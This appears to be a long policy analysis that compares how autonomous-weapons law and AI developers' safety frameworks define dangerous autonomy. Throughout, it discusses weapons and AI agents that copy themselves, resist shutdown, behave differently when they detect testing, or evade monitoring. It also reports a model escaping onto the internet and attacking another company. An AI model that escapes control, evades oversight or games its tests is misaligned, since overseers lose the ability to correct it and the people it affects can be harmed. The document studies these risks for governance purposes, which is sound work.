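This means the duty is only as strict as the orders. An order to attack tanks on a particular road in the next hour leaves the drone little to plan, but an order to destroy the enemy's armour in a province by Friday leaves it nearly everything, and it could replan for days without changing its parameters. Self-protection is the more worrying half of Türkiye's example. It includes dodging a missile but also destroying the launcher before it fires, and a capable planner may well select the second as more effective. Whether the drone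 may do that depends on whether anyone wrote down the limits of self-protection.

The December draft was looser still, covering only "significant" changes. The July draft may have been stricter, because Human Rights Watch summarized it as assuring that only a human can change the target and mission parameters.

Paragraph 32 may do more than 36(d) here. Someone who plays a strong chess program can be confident of losing without being able to predict a single move. Similarly, users of a planning weapon could be fairly sure it would destroy the tanks but much less sure how. How it does so matters under IHL because civilians may be in the way. If better planning makes the effects of an attack too hard to anticipate and limit, paragraph 32 prohibits the weapon's use. Paragraph 32 therefore tracks planning, though indirectly and without a threshold. Singapore stressed in the debate that the legal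 standard is forward-looking and doesn't demand perfect prediction. Canada suggested the phrase "reasonably anticipated". A government that wants to use the drone has plenty of room to decide that it can anticipate the effects well enough.

A tighter limit on targets would make replanning less dangerous. The December draft included a measure restricting autonomous weapons to military objects, but the July draft did not. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a restriction to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. It gave the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to civilian use before the strike. The longer a weapon plans and waits, the more likely the bus is to have changed status, whereas a tank usually remains a military objective.

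### A weapon that copies itself

None of the measures in the December draft mentions copying. Suppose the drone's software can install itself on other drones in the fleet, perhaps to replace ones the enemy has shot down. The most relevant measures are the limits on scale, which in December included the number of engagements a weapon can undertake autonomously. The chair's suggestions in the last week left that number out, and Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. Without it, ten copies could carry out ten times as many attacks within the same area and time limit. Even a limit on engagements helps only if it applies to the whole fleet rather than to each drone.

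Because the deactivation duty in the December draft uses the words "and/or", a drone with a timer that destroys it after an hour would comply even if it had no off switch. Self-destruction is enough for a munition that exists in one place, but destroying one drone does nothing to a copy of its software on another. If the second drone is armed and can find its own targets, it is also an autonomous weapon, and the same duty applies to it. A copy on an office server with no weapon attached falls outside paragraph 25, so no state has a duty under these paragraphs to be able to switch it off, even though AI safety researchers would worry about that copy most.

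The measure works better against a system that resists shutdown, at least on a literal reading of the December wording. States should ensure that people "can" deactivate the weapon, so a weapon that evades its off switch fails the test even if the switch seemed to work at the factory. The ICRC read "can" similarly during the debate, as requiring that users be able to do the things listed, whether or not they ever do them. A less scrupulous government could argue that installing the switch was enough to comply. China's "impossibility of termination" was similarly broad, since it applied regardless of why nobody could stop the weapon.

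The duties also mostly concern use, but a system that can copy itself might escape a test network before any army has used it. The December draft partly addressed this by requiring states to take its prohibitions and measures into account in design and development, and to refrain from making or stockpiling weapons that cannot comply with IHL. Chile, Cuba, New Zealand and the Philippines regretted the loss of the rule on making such weapons, according to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, although the Philippines said it understood the reasons. The references to design and development are gone too, so the main check before use is legal review. A reviewer assessing whether a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians has no particular reason to check whether its software can escape a test network.

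### A weapon that behaves differently under test

Some AI models recognize when someone is testing them, as a later section describes. A weapon running on such a model might pass its legal review by behaving differently than it would in the field.

Paragraph 39(c) of the July draft came closest to dealing with this. According to the ICRC, it required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. A weapon that behaves safely in tests but not in combat is not predictable in any useful sense, and traceability might at least help investigators find out why its behaviour changed. The four terms were absent in December. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, asked for their return in March, and they were back by July. On 3 September Chile complained that explainability no longer had the same standing as the other three, and according to Human Rights Watch, all four had been removed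 by the time of adoption.

What remains is weaker. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair told the preparatory meeting the following week that the measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of a weapon in different circumstances. That understanding comes largely from testing, and the weapon might be able to detect that it is being tested. The December draft called for "realistic simulations" in operational environments, but Stop Killer Robots was wary of relying on them. More realism helps if it makes a test indistinguishable from combat. Otherwise the weapon may still detect the test, and the evaluators will have more confidence in a misleading result.

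In principle, paragraph 32 prohibits a state from using a weapon that it knows behaves differently under test, because the state can't honestly say that it can anticipate the weapon's effects. But the prohibition depends on the state knowing this, and nothing in the December measures or the later additions specifically required anyone to check whether a weapon recognizes tests.

Under the December draft, states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon finds and engages targets, but the review comes too late if the weapon modifies itself during a mission. A state could comply by switching off learning before each launch, and getting states to do this is probably the most useful thing the duty could achieve. Switching off learning wouldn't help with a model that can distinguish a test from a battle when it leaves the factory.

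### The agent next door

All of these duties apply only to weapons that meet paragraph 25. Paragraphs 32 and 36 therefore don't apply to an AI agent that plans strikes for officers to approve, even if it replans freely, learns from each day's fighting and resists attempts to shut it down. IHL still governs the attacks that the officers order, but it doesn't require them to keep the agent's off switch working.

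An army could run the same model in an agent at headquarters and in an armed drone. It would then have to consider deactivation and mission parameters for the drone's copy but not for the headquarters copy, even though the latter probably has more computing power and better network access and helps choose far more targets.

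## How national military doctrine defines autonomy

The duties in the GGE's report are not yet binding, but the US military has followed its own rules on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The directive defines autonomy by function, much as paragraph 25 does. In 2017, Britain instead reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that understand what a commander wants, so almost no machines qualified.

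### Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists at the time.

The January reissue of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) drops the word "human" before "operator". The meaning is unchanged because the glossary defines an operator as a person, so an AI agent can't be the operator. If an agent picks a gun's targets and no person approves them, no operator has intervened.

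The Congressional Research Service (2025) called the GGE's provisional wording of November 2024 similar to the directive's. The text that the GGE adopted in 2026 lists "identify" as well as "select" and "engage", but this makes little difference because the directive defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement. A bigger difference is that the directive doesn't require the weapon to be able to kill, and also covers non-lethal and non-kinetic force, such as jamming.

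The directive has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to impact, as long as a person decides what to attack. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a particular model of tank. The GGE chair explained "specific group" in very similar terms in September 2026, so paragraph 25 excludes roughly the weapons that the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous.

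In *NOTEWORTHY*, Scharre (2023) describes the 2023 reissue as the first major update since 2012, when he led the group that drafted the original. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the reissue added clarifications, a flowchart and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

A larger revision may be coming. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that on 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, described the order as a sweeping revision of Biden-era limits on military AI. The memorandum puts the 2023 rules described below up for revision.

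### Who has to approve a weapon

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Among other things, they check that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

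Four kinds of weapon don't need this senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to act autonomously.
- Weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target objects rather than people.
- Supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against objects.
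- Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

The Phalanx gun is an autonomous weapon under the directive, but it presumably qualifies as a defensive system when it shoots at missiles, so the Pentagon doesn't need three senior officials to approve another one. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive that review for any weapon in cases of urgent military need.

It is hard to tell how often the Pentagon uses the process. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding that no weapon was known to have gone through it. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons. There may have been no reviews, or the Pentagon may have kept them secret.

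The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is the most important one here because it depends on intention. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets unaided, but semi-autonomous if the military *intends* to use it only on targets a person has selected, so the same weapon can fit both definitions. Just Security, a law and policy site, reported in July 2026 that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone".

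If a software update lets an attack drone find its own targets, the drone meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, even if the army tells its crews never to use that function. But the army doesn't have to put the drone through senior review, because it doesn't intend to operate it that way. Commanders who later want to use the function must go back for approval. The duty to hold a review therefore depends on the army's plans, even though the definition depends on what the weapon can do. The delegates in Geneva avoided this reliance on intent when they chose "capable of" over "designed to".

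The directive comes closest to tracking planning ability in its rule for weapons that have already passed review, which goes further than paragraph 25. These weapons need a new review if their algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that the old approval no longer covers them. Adding a long-range planner to an approved tank-hunting drone could well meet that test. But no measured level of planning ability triggers the review, so officials decide what counts as substantial. The rule is also written for changes made by people at the Pentagon or a contractor. A drone that improves its own planning in the field would change before officials could hold the review, which is meant to come before formal development.

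### The cyberspace exemption

The directive exempts some systems altogether, including mines, unguided munitions, unarmed vehicles and anything that isn't a weapon system. The first exemption on the list is "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* already mentioned this exemption before the directive's 2023 reissue.

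The directive covers a drone that chooses which enemy radios to jam, although the drone doesn't need senior review if it only jams. It doesn't cover a computer worm that chooses which radios to disable, even though the drone can be in only one place at a time and eventually runs out of fuel, while the worm may spread to machines its makers never meant to reach.

Paragraph 25 leaves it unclear whether a self-copying cyber agent could count as an autonomous weapon. Directive 3000.09 excludes such agents, even if they could kill someone, so its testing and shutdown requirements don't apply to the military software most likely to produce a loss of control in the AI safety sense. Other US rules may well restrict these agents.

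### Unintended engagements

The directive is meant to prevent "unintended engagements", the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators didn't intend to target. The term includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. This is what loss of control usually means in weapons law.

The directive's aim is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission. It doesn't demand the lowest possible risk, which its glossary points out a weapon could achieve by never engaging a target. It lists possible causes of failure, including coding errors, jamming, decoys, cyberattacks and confusion between operator and machine. The list is open-ended, so it could include a model that pursues a goal its developers never intended, but none of the listed causes resembles that.

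US policy doesn't require a person to approve each attack, although many people believe it requires a human "in the loop". The 2023 directive requires "appropriate" human judgment, which a person may exercise before launch. CSIS's earlier paper pointed out that the phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy and that the directive didn't ban autonomous weapons. The 2023 text doesn't ban them either.

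The rules on stopping an attack are more specific:

- A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing.
- Operators need clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off.
- The military must be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that show unintended behaviour. This comes from the Pentagon's AI ethics principles, which the directive applies to weapons.
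- Before fielding, tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct such behaviour.

The Pentagon requires only "operator-supervised" weapons to let a person intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. It may also approve a weapon that nobody supervises during the attack, but that weapon must stop itself when it reaches its limits. Both approaches work well when the likely failure is a broken sensor or a lost radio link, but less well when the software that interprets the limits fails.

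Testing might catch some of this. The directive requires "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody designed, and testers could treat an attempt to copy software to another machine as an example. They could also check whether a weapon behaves differently when it recognizes a test, but nothing requires them to. The directive calls for realistic conditions and adaptive adversaries, but those adversaries are enemy forces, not the weapon being tested.

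### When the agent plans the attack

Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued a memo in January 2026 on speeding up the military's use of AI. According to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, it provides for AI agents in everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". The kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it. The memo also calls for removing bureaucratic barriers to AI. Hegseth told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

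The memo treats planning a campaign and executing a kill chain as two ends of one range, but the directive treats them very differently. Suppose a general orders an agent at headquarters to stop an enemy division from crossing a river this week. The agent studies the roads, predicts where the division will go and recommends strikes on three bridges, which an officer approves. The agent is a decision-support system, so the directive doesn't apply to it, however far ahead it can plan.

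If the officer is removed and the agent sends its orders straight to the missiles, the agent and the missiles together can select and engage targets without an operator, so the directive probably applies. Whether it does depends on what counts as part of the weapon system. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons with all the related equipment, people and means of delivery needed for self-sufficiency. A missile battery that can't fire until the agent gives it a target arguably needs the agent to be self-sufficient, which would make the agent part of the weapon system. The argument for including the agent is weaker if the battery can also take targets from a human crew.

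*Defining Autonomy* argues that officials still think of an autonomous weapon as the drone or munition that does the damage, even though software may now determine what that drone hits and when. CSIS wants the definition to name such software. The current wording can already be read to include it, but a lawyer who wanted to avoid a review could read it more narrowly.

Planning ability does not matter by itself under either reading. An agent that fires missiles comes under the directive even if it is mediocre, but a brilliant agent does not if it instead persuades a tired officer to approve every strike. Senator Ruben Gallego seems to have had a similar concern when he asked, in a June 2026 letter about the coming update, how it would prevent friendly fire. His question covered targeting recommendations as well as weapons (Gallego, 2026).

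NSPM-11 may help here because, according to CSIS, it requires "controllability" of AI systems themselves, not only of the munitions they direct. Controllability means the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. If the Pentagon applied that rule to the agent at headquarters, the rule would cover whether the agent can be shut off, even when an officer approves each strike. That would improve on both the 2023 directive and the Geneva duties.

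### Britain's higher bar

The British Ministry of Defence defined autonomy very differently in its 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft. An autonomous system had to be capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction". It would use that understanding and its perception of its surroundings to choose among several courses of action and bring about the desired result without depending on human oversight. The doctrine called a machine "automated" if it followed programmed rules and someone who knew the rules could predict what it would do.

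By this standard the Phalanx gun is automated, and so is a drone that attacks whatever matches a stored picture of a tank. An autonomous aircraft ordered to protect a convoy would choose whether to scout ahead or stay close, and would change its plan if the convoy took another road.

The definition made it easy for Britain to say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and didn't intend to develop any. According to the doctrine, such systems didn't yet exist and might never exist. In 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI complained that the definition was out of step with those of most other governments and asked ministers to change it. The complaint was fair, because a promise not to build something that nobody can build hardly constrains a government, and this one didn't cover the weapons that other states were arguing about.

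Britain has since moved towards functional language. Its 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but it doesn't formally define autonomous weapons by those functions. In 2023 the government told another Lords committee that it had no official definition of an autonomous weapon, partly because a narrow one could soon be out of date.

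The 2017 definition covered no existing system when it was written, but it might now cover the agent at headquarters, if anyone applied it beyond aircraft. Current AI agents can take an order in plain language, compare several plans and revise the chosen one when something goes wrong. Whether they "understand" the order is debatable, but they do much of what the doctrine described.

### NATO and Russia

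NATO's official terminology also describes autonomy in terms of goals. An autonomous system "decides and acts to accomplish desired goals, within defined parameters", using acquired knowledge and "an evolving situational awareness". It follows the best course of action, which may be unpredictable. "Situational awareness" has its military meaning here, so a system can meet the definition without any information about itself.

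The NATO entry defines a word rather than a weapon, so it might cover an autonomous lawnmower, and it imposes no duties. It comes closer than the directive to what AI safety researchers mean by autonomy, because it mentions goals and unpredictable behaviour. But the phrase "within defined parameters", read literally, implies that a system that breaks out of its parameters is no longer autonomous. The phrase probably describes how NATO expects such systems to work, but it makes the definition poorly suited to thinking about loss of control.

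Russia's definition, in its papers for the Geneva talks, is narrower in another way. It covers a fully autonomous unmanned device, other than a munition, that carries out combat and support missions without any involvement by an operator. Russia could use the munitions exclusion to leave out its own V2U drone, which attacks by flying into its target. CSIS names the V2U as the closest anyone has come to full autonomy in the field. Because the definition rules out any operator involvement, Russia could also exclude a system whose operator does almost anything during the mission.

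### Function or understanding

The table applies the test from paragraph 25 to these definitions, adding one ability at a time. The last column uses "situational awareness" in the AI safety sense.

| Definition | What counts as autonomous | What follows | Planning | Self-replication | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2023 | A weapon that can select and engage targets without further operator intervention | Testing and legal review, plus senior review unless exempt | Same category, but possibly a new review | Same category, and cyber tools stay exempt | No change |
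| UK doctrine, 2017 | A system that understands higher-level intent and chooses how to achieve it | Britain said it would not develop such weapons | Could bring a system in | No change | No change |
| UK policy, 2022 | No formal definition, but a rule for weapons that identify, select and attack targets | Context-appropriate human involvement | No change | No change | No change |
| NATO terminology | A system that decides and acts towards goals within set parameters | Nothing | Could bring a system in | No change | No change |
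| Russian papers for Geneva | An unmanned device, not a munition, that works without any operator involvement | No new rules, in Russia's view | Changes only if it replaces the operator | No change | No change |

The United States defended the functional approach in a 2024 submission to the UN. It argued that what matters is whether people rely on a weapon to select and engage targets, which the sophistication of the machine's reasoning doesn't determine. It also opposed defining "levels" of autonomy or particular technical criteria, because technical progress could make them obsolete.

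This is a good argument, since a weapon doesn't have to be sophisticated to kill the wrong people. A functional definition can also cover both a gun from 1980 and a future drone without being rewritten, and it doesn't need to mention AI. In *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), a Pentagon official made the same point about the 2023 reissue, saying that not all autonomous weapons will use AI.

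The resulting category is too large to treat every weapon in it alike. No navy wants to put each new missile-defence gun through the same process as a drone that hunts people. The Pentagon therefore exempts some weapons based on their targets, supervision and intended use. These criteria are sensible for judging the risk of an unintended engagement, but they leave out how well a weapon plans and whether it can copy itself. Two drones with the same targets and supervision therefore get the same treatment even if only one of them could outwit its operators.

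A definition based on understanding avoids this because it is about the machine's abilities. But it can demand so much that it excludes every weapon in service, as Britain's did and as the early Chinese and French definitions nearly did. It is also hard to test, because there is no agreed way to show that a machine understands an order, whereas an inspector can watch a gun fire without a sailor's approval. A ministry that wants to keep its drone out of the category can always say that the drone is only following rules.

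## How AI developers and regulators define dangerous autonomy

AI developers want to define a machine by its abilities, as the 2017 British doctrine did, and they face much the same problem. They try to solve it by choosing abilities that someone can measure. For example, an evaluator can give a model a cloud account and see whether it sets up a working copy of itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework with capability thresholds. The European Union and California have since written rules that require developers to have such a framework.

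### From replication to research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included self-replication in their first definitions of dangerous autonomy. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, used "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a trigger for stricter safeguards. OpenAI's first framework, that December, tracked "model autonomy", and its top level included a model that could survive and copy itself in the wild with little human direction. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists autonomy as one of the framework's domains. A model reached the autonomy threshold if it could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.

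Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now have no separate threshold for self-replication. In October 2024 Anthropic turned its threshold into a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing but not automatically bring stricter safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI demoted self-replication to a list of "research categories". Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that this list also covers whether a model can hide its capabilities or prevent its own shutdown. Google's current framework has no autonomy domain.

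The companies gave different reasons. Anthropic chose replication partly to have some threshold while it worked out what the threats were, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It later decided that replication at the level it had picked didn't justify the stricter safeguards. OpenAI's research categories cover risks that people understand poorly or can't yet evaluate well, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Google DeepMind (2025) argued that models good enough to speed up AI research could also act in ways nobody directed, and that developers would probably build them into AI development.

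Automated AI research has replaced replication as the central concern. Anthropic argues that it could speed up AI progress so much that all the other threats develop very quickly. This seems right about danger inside an AI company, because a model that accelerates research leads to successors that nobody has tested, while a copy is no more capable than the original. But the planning agent at a military headquarters may never do AI research, and copying itself to another network is one of the more obvious ways it could escape its owners' control.

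### Where the thresholds lie

Two thresholds in Anthropic's policy concern autonomy. The first covers "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". A system meets it if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

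This threshold is unusual because it depends on a model's access as well as its capability. A model could cross it without becoming more capable if a customer connects it to more important systems. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors, and perhaps later to systems "deployed within government".

The second threshold is for automated research. In principle it includes any field where fast progress could threaten international security, and the policy names weapons development as an example. For now Anthropic evaluates only AI research. It can reach the threshold in either of two ways:

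- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five.
- The pace of AI progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly a substantial part of the reason.

Doubling the pace means fitting two normal years of progress into one. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, the yearly gain is ninefold, and doubling the pace would raise it to 9 × 9, or 81. Anthropic compares the actual pace with the fastest it has sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It also compares the actual pace with the one it would expect without that help. The second comparison is partly guesswork, because nobody can observe what its researchers would have achieved this year without AI.

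Crossing the threshold doesn't stop development. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work, search the logs for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems, and publish its findings for outside review. It also recommends much stronger measures for the whole industry, including defences against employees as senior as the chief executive. It won't commit to adopting these measures unilaterally because it thinks developers with weaker protections would then set the pace of development. It promises to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it clearly leads its competitors, though it says it might pause in others.

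The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks model capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" for self-improvement if it would add as much to what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024 as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it leads to new generations of models in a fifth of the time they took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI doesn't release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards during development too.

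The company published the second, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to explain how it complies with European and Californian rules. It has three tiers for loss of control, and they name the abilities that weapons definitions leave out:

- A model in the first tier completes multi-step tasks but falls short of human experts. It can tell that someone is evaluating it, if prompted.
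- In the second tier it matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring.
- In the third it outperforms the best experts and works alone for long periods. Its situational awareness and stealth are good enough that monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control.

OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory" except where they concern self-improvement. The third is hard to verify because the ability in question includes being able to defeat the test, a problem that didn't arise for the British doctrine.

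Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) sets "critical" levels for severe risks and, since April 2026, lower "tracked" levels for significant ones. The critical levels relevant to autonomy cover AI research. In the previous version, a model reached one of them if it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms, at a comparable cost. The new tracked level, "Stealth and Situational Awareness", seems to be based on an earlier warning level for models with enough of both that Google couldn't rule out that they would significantly undermine human control.

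Google tests how close a model is to each level before its first external release. At a critical level, it prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. At the tracked level, the company can instead judge that a model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make its abilities dangerous. So Google could release a model that is good at hiding things from its overseers if it judges that the model is very unlikely to do so. These deployment conditions apply to external releases and high-risk internal use, but not to further development.

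### Who decides that a model has crossed

The developers set these thresholds and, for the most part, also decide whether their models have met them. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that it was getting harder to rule out its research threshold with confidence and that doing so took judgments "more subjective than we would like". In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the company's risk report from that month didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

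Anthropic's next assessment, in August, was very close to the threshold. It put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking that they hadn't.

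On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it announced in an amended share prospectus that the company had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and the models it expects to build. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. It makes sense to count expectations, because the research behind faster progress is finished before the progress shows up on benchmarks. But outsiders can't check the decision, since Anthropic hasn't published enough of the forecasts behind it.

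OpenAI has had a similar dispute over hacking. One of its models escaped onto the internet in July 2026 and attacked another company. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold, the company needed to explain how that threshold works. The article gives one possible answer, which is that Critical requires a more severe type of vulnerability. The argument was about the cyber category because OpenAI's framework has no threshold for escaping. In another announcement, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a model newer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

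Outside testers evaluate some dangerous capabilities but not others. According to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, the documentation for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 listed external evaluators for every tracked category except self-improvement; government institutes, for example, had tested the model's hacking ability. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, welcomes the new levels but finds that Google still relies on its own judgment with little external accountability.

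A general deciding whether a drone upgrade is "substantial" under Directive 3000.09 has the same conflict of interest. The developers at least publicly commit to a description of the ability that worries them, so METR can disagree with Anthropic about a specific number.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Independent experts led the drafting, which involved nearly a thousand participants, including AI companies, academics, campaigners and civil society groups.

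Developers who sign the code's safety chapter have to assess four risks, including loss of control. The code describes this as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It says this may come from misalignment, self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to having its goals changed, power-seeking, or a model creating or improving other AI systems on its own.

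An appendix separates capabilities from propensities. The capabilities developers should consider include:

- operating autonomously
- long-horizon planning, forecasting or strategising
- reasoning about itself, including whether someone is evaluating it
- evading human oversight
- replicating or improving itself
- automating AI research

One list covers capabilities, such as offensive hacking, controlling physical systems, and acquiring or spreading weapons, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Another covers propensities, such as misalignment with human intent, "lawlessness", harmful resistance to having its goals changed, and colluding with other AI systems. A third covers access, such as the tools a model can use and how much human oversight it gets.

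The code shows that a text with many parties can name these abilities, which is some evidence that they are not too technical or speculative for negotiators. But agreeing on the code was easier than reaching agreement in Geneva. The experts chose the final wording and no participant had a veto, while any state in the GGE can block a phrase. The code also didn't require any army to give anything up.

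The AI Act itself is a better precedent, because governments negotiated it. Its recital 110 mentions risks from models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'", and from models that train other models. But a recital explains a law without imposing duties, and the EU's governments could adopt the Act by qualified majority, without unanimous agreement.

The code also names abilities without saying how much of each is too much. Signatories set their own risk tiers, which must be measurable and refer to capabilities. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control are one example. OpenAI's definition of loss of control repeats much of the code's wording but omits self-replication and mentions self-improvement twice. Its top tier comes closest to covering self-replication, with the example of a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures".

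### California's wording

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

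The law describes what a model does and how much harm results. It doesn't mention planning, self-replication or situational awareness, and gaining an ability doesn't by itself change how the law treats a model. But large developers have to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around their oversight. Assessing that risk is hard without looking at the model's abilities.

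SB 53 also requires developers to report certain incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it is excluded, which is sensible because developers would otherwise have a reason to stop running such evaluations.

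The phrase "evading the control of its … user" is unusual in a law, and neither paragraph 25 nor the US directive's definition of an autonomous weapon has an equivalent. If an army is the user, an agent that quietly ignores a general's order to stand down fits the phrase well.

### The agent at headquarters

The table adds the same three abilities to an AI model that earlier sections added to weapons.

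| Rule | Planning | Self-replication | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Counts towards the misalignment threshold | No threshold of its own since 2024 | Not named, though "subterfuge" may depend on it |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Under study as "long-range autonomy" | Under study | Under study where it helps a model hide abilities |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Part of all three tiers | Close to an example in the top tier | Part of the bottom and top tiers |
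| Google's framework | Matters if it helps automate AI research | No level of its own | Has a tracked level |
| EU code | Developers consider it | Developers consider it | Developers consider it |
| SB 53 | Not named | Not named | Not named |

Most of these rules track at least one ability that paragraph 25 omits. They also don't require a weapon to be present, so in principle they could cover an agent that recommends strikes for officers to approve, but applying them to the army is difficult.

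The AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the operator is a ministry or a private contractor. The Act therefore doesn't cover an AI agent that a European army uses only to plan strikes, but it does cover a civilian emergency service's use of the same system to plan evacuations.

The exclusion refers to systems, however, while the code's duties apply to general-purpose models. If the agent runs on a model that a company also sells to the public in Europe, the company still has to assess that model for loss of control. It might find before release that the model plans well and can tell when it is being tested. But the code does not require the army to repeat the assessment after retraining the model on its own war games and connecting it to its own networks, even though the agent in use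 would then differ from what the company's evaluators tested.

SB 53 also excludes risks from the lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. The law therefore doesn't cover a strike that the Pentagon lawfully orders on an agent's advice, even if it kills more than 50 people. If an agent evades the Pentagon's control, the law arguably still applies, because the agent's actions could hardly count as lawful government activity. But the duty to report falls on the developer, who might never hear about an incident on a classified network.

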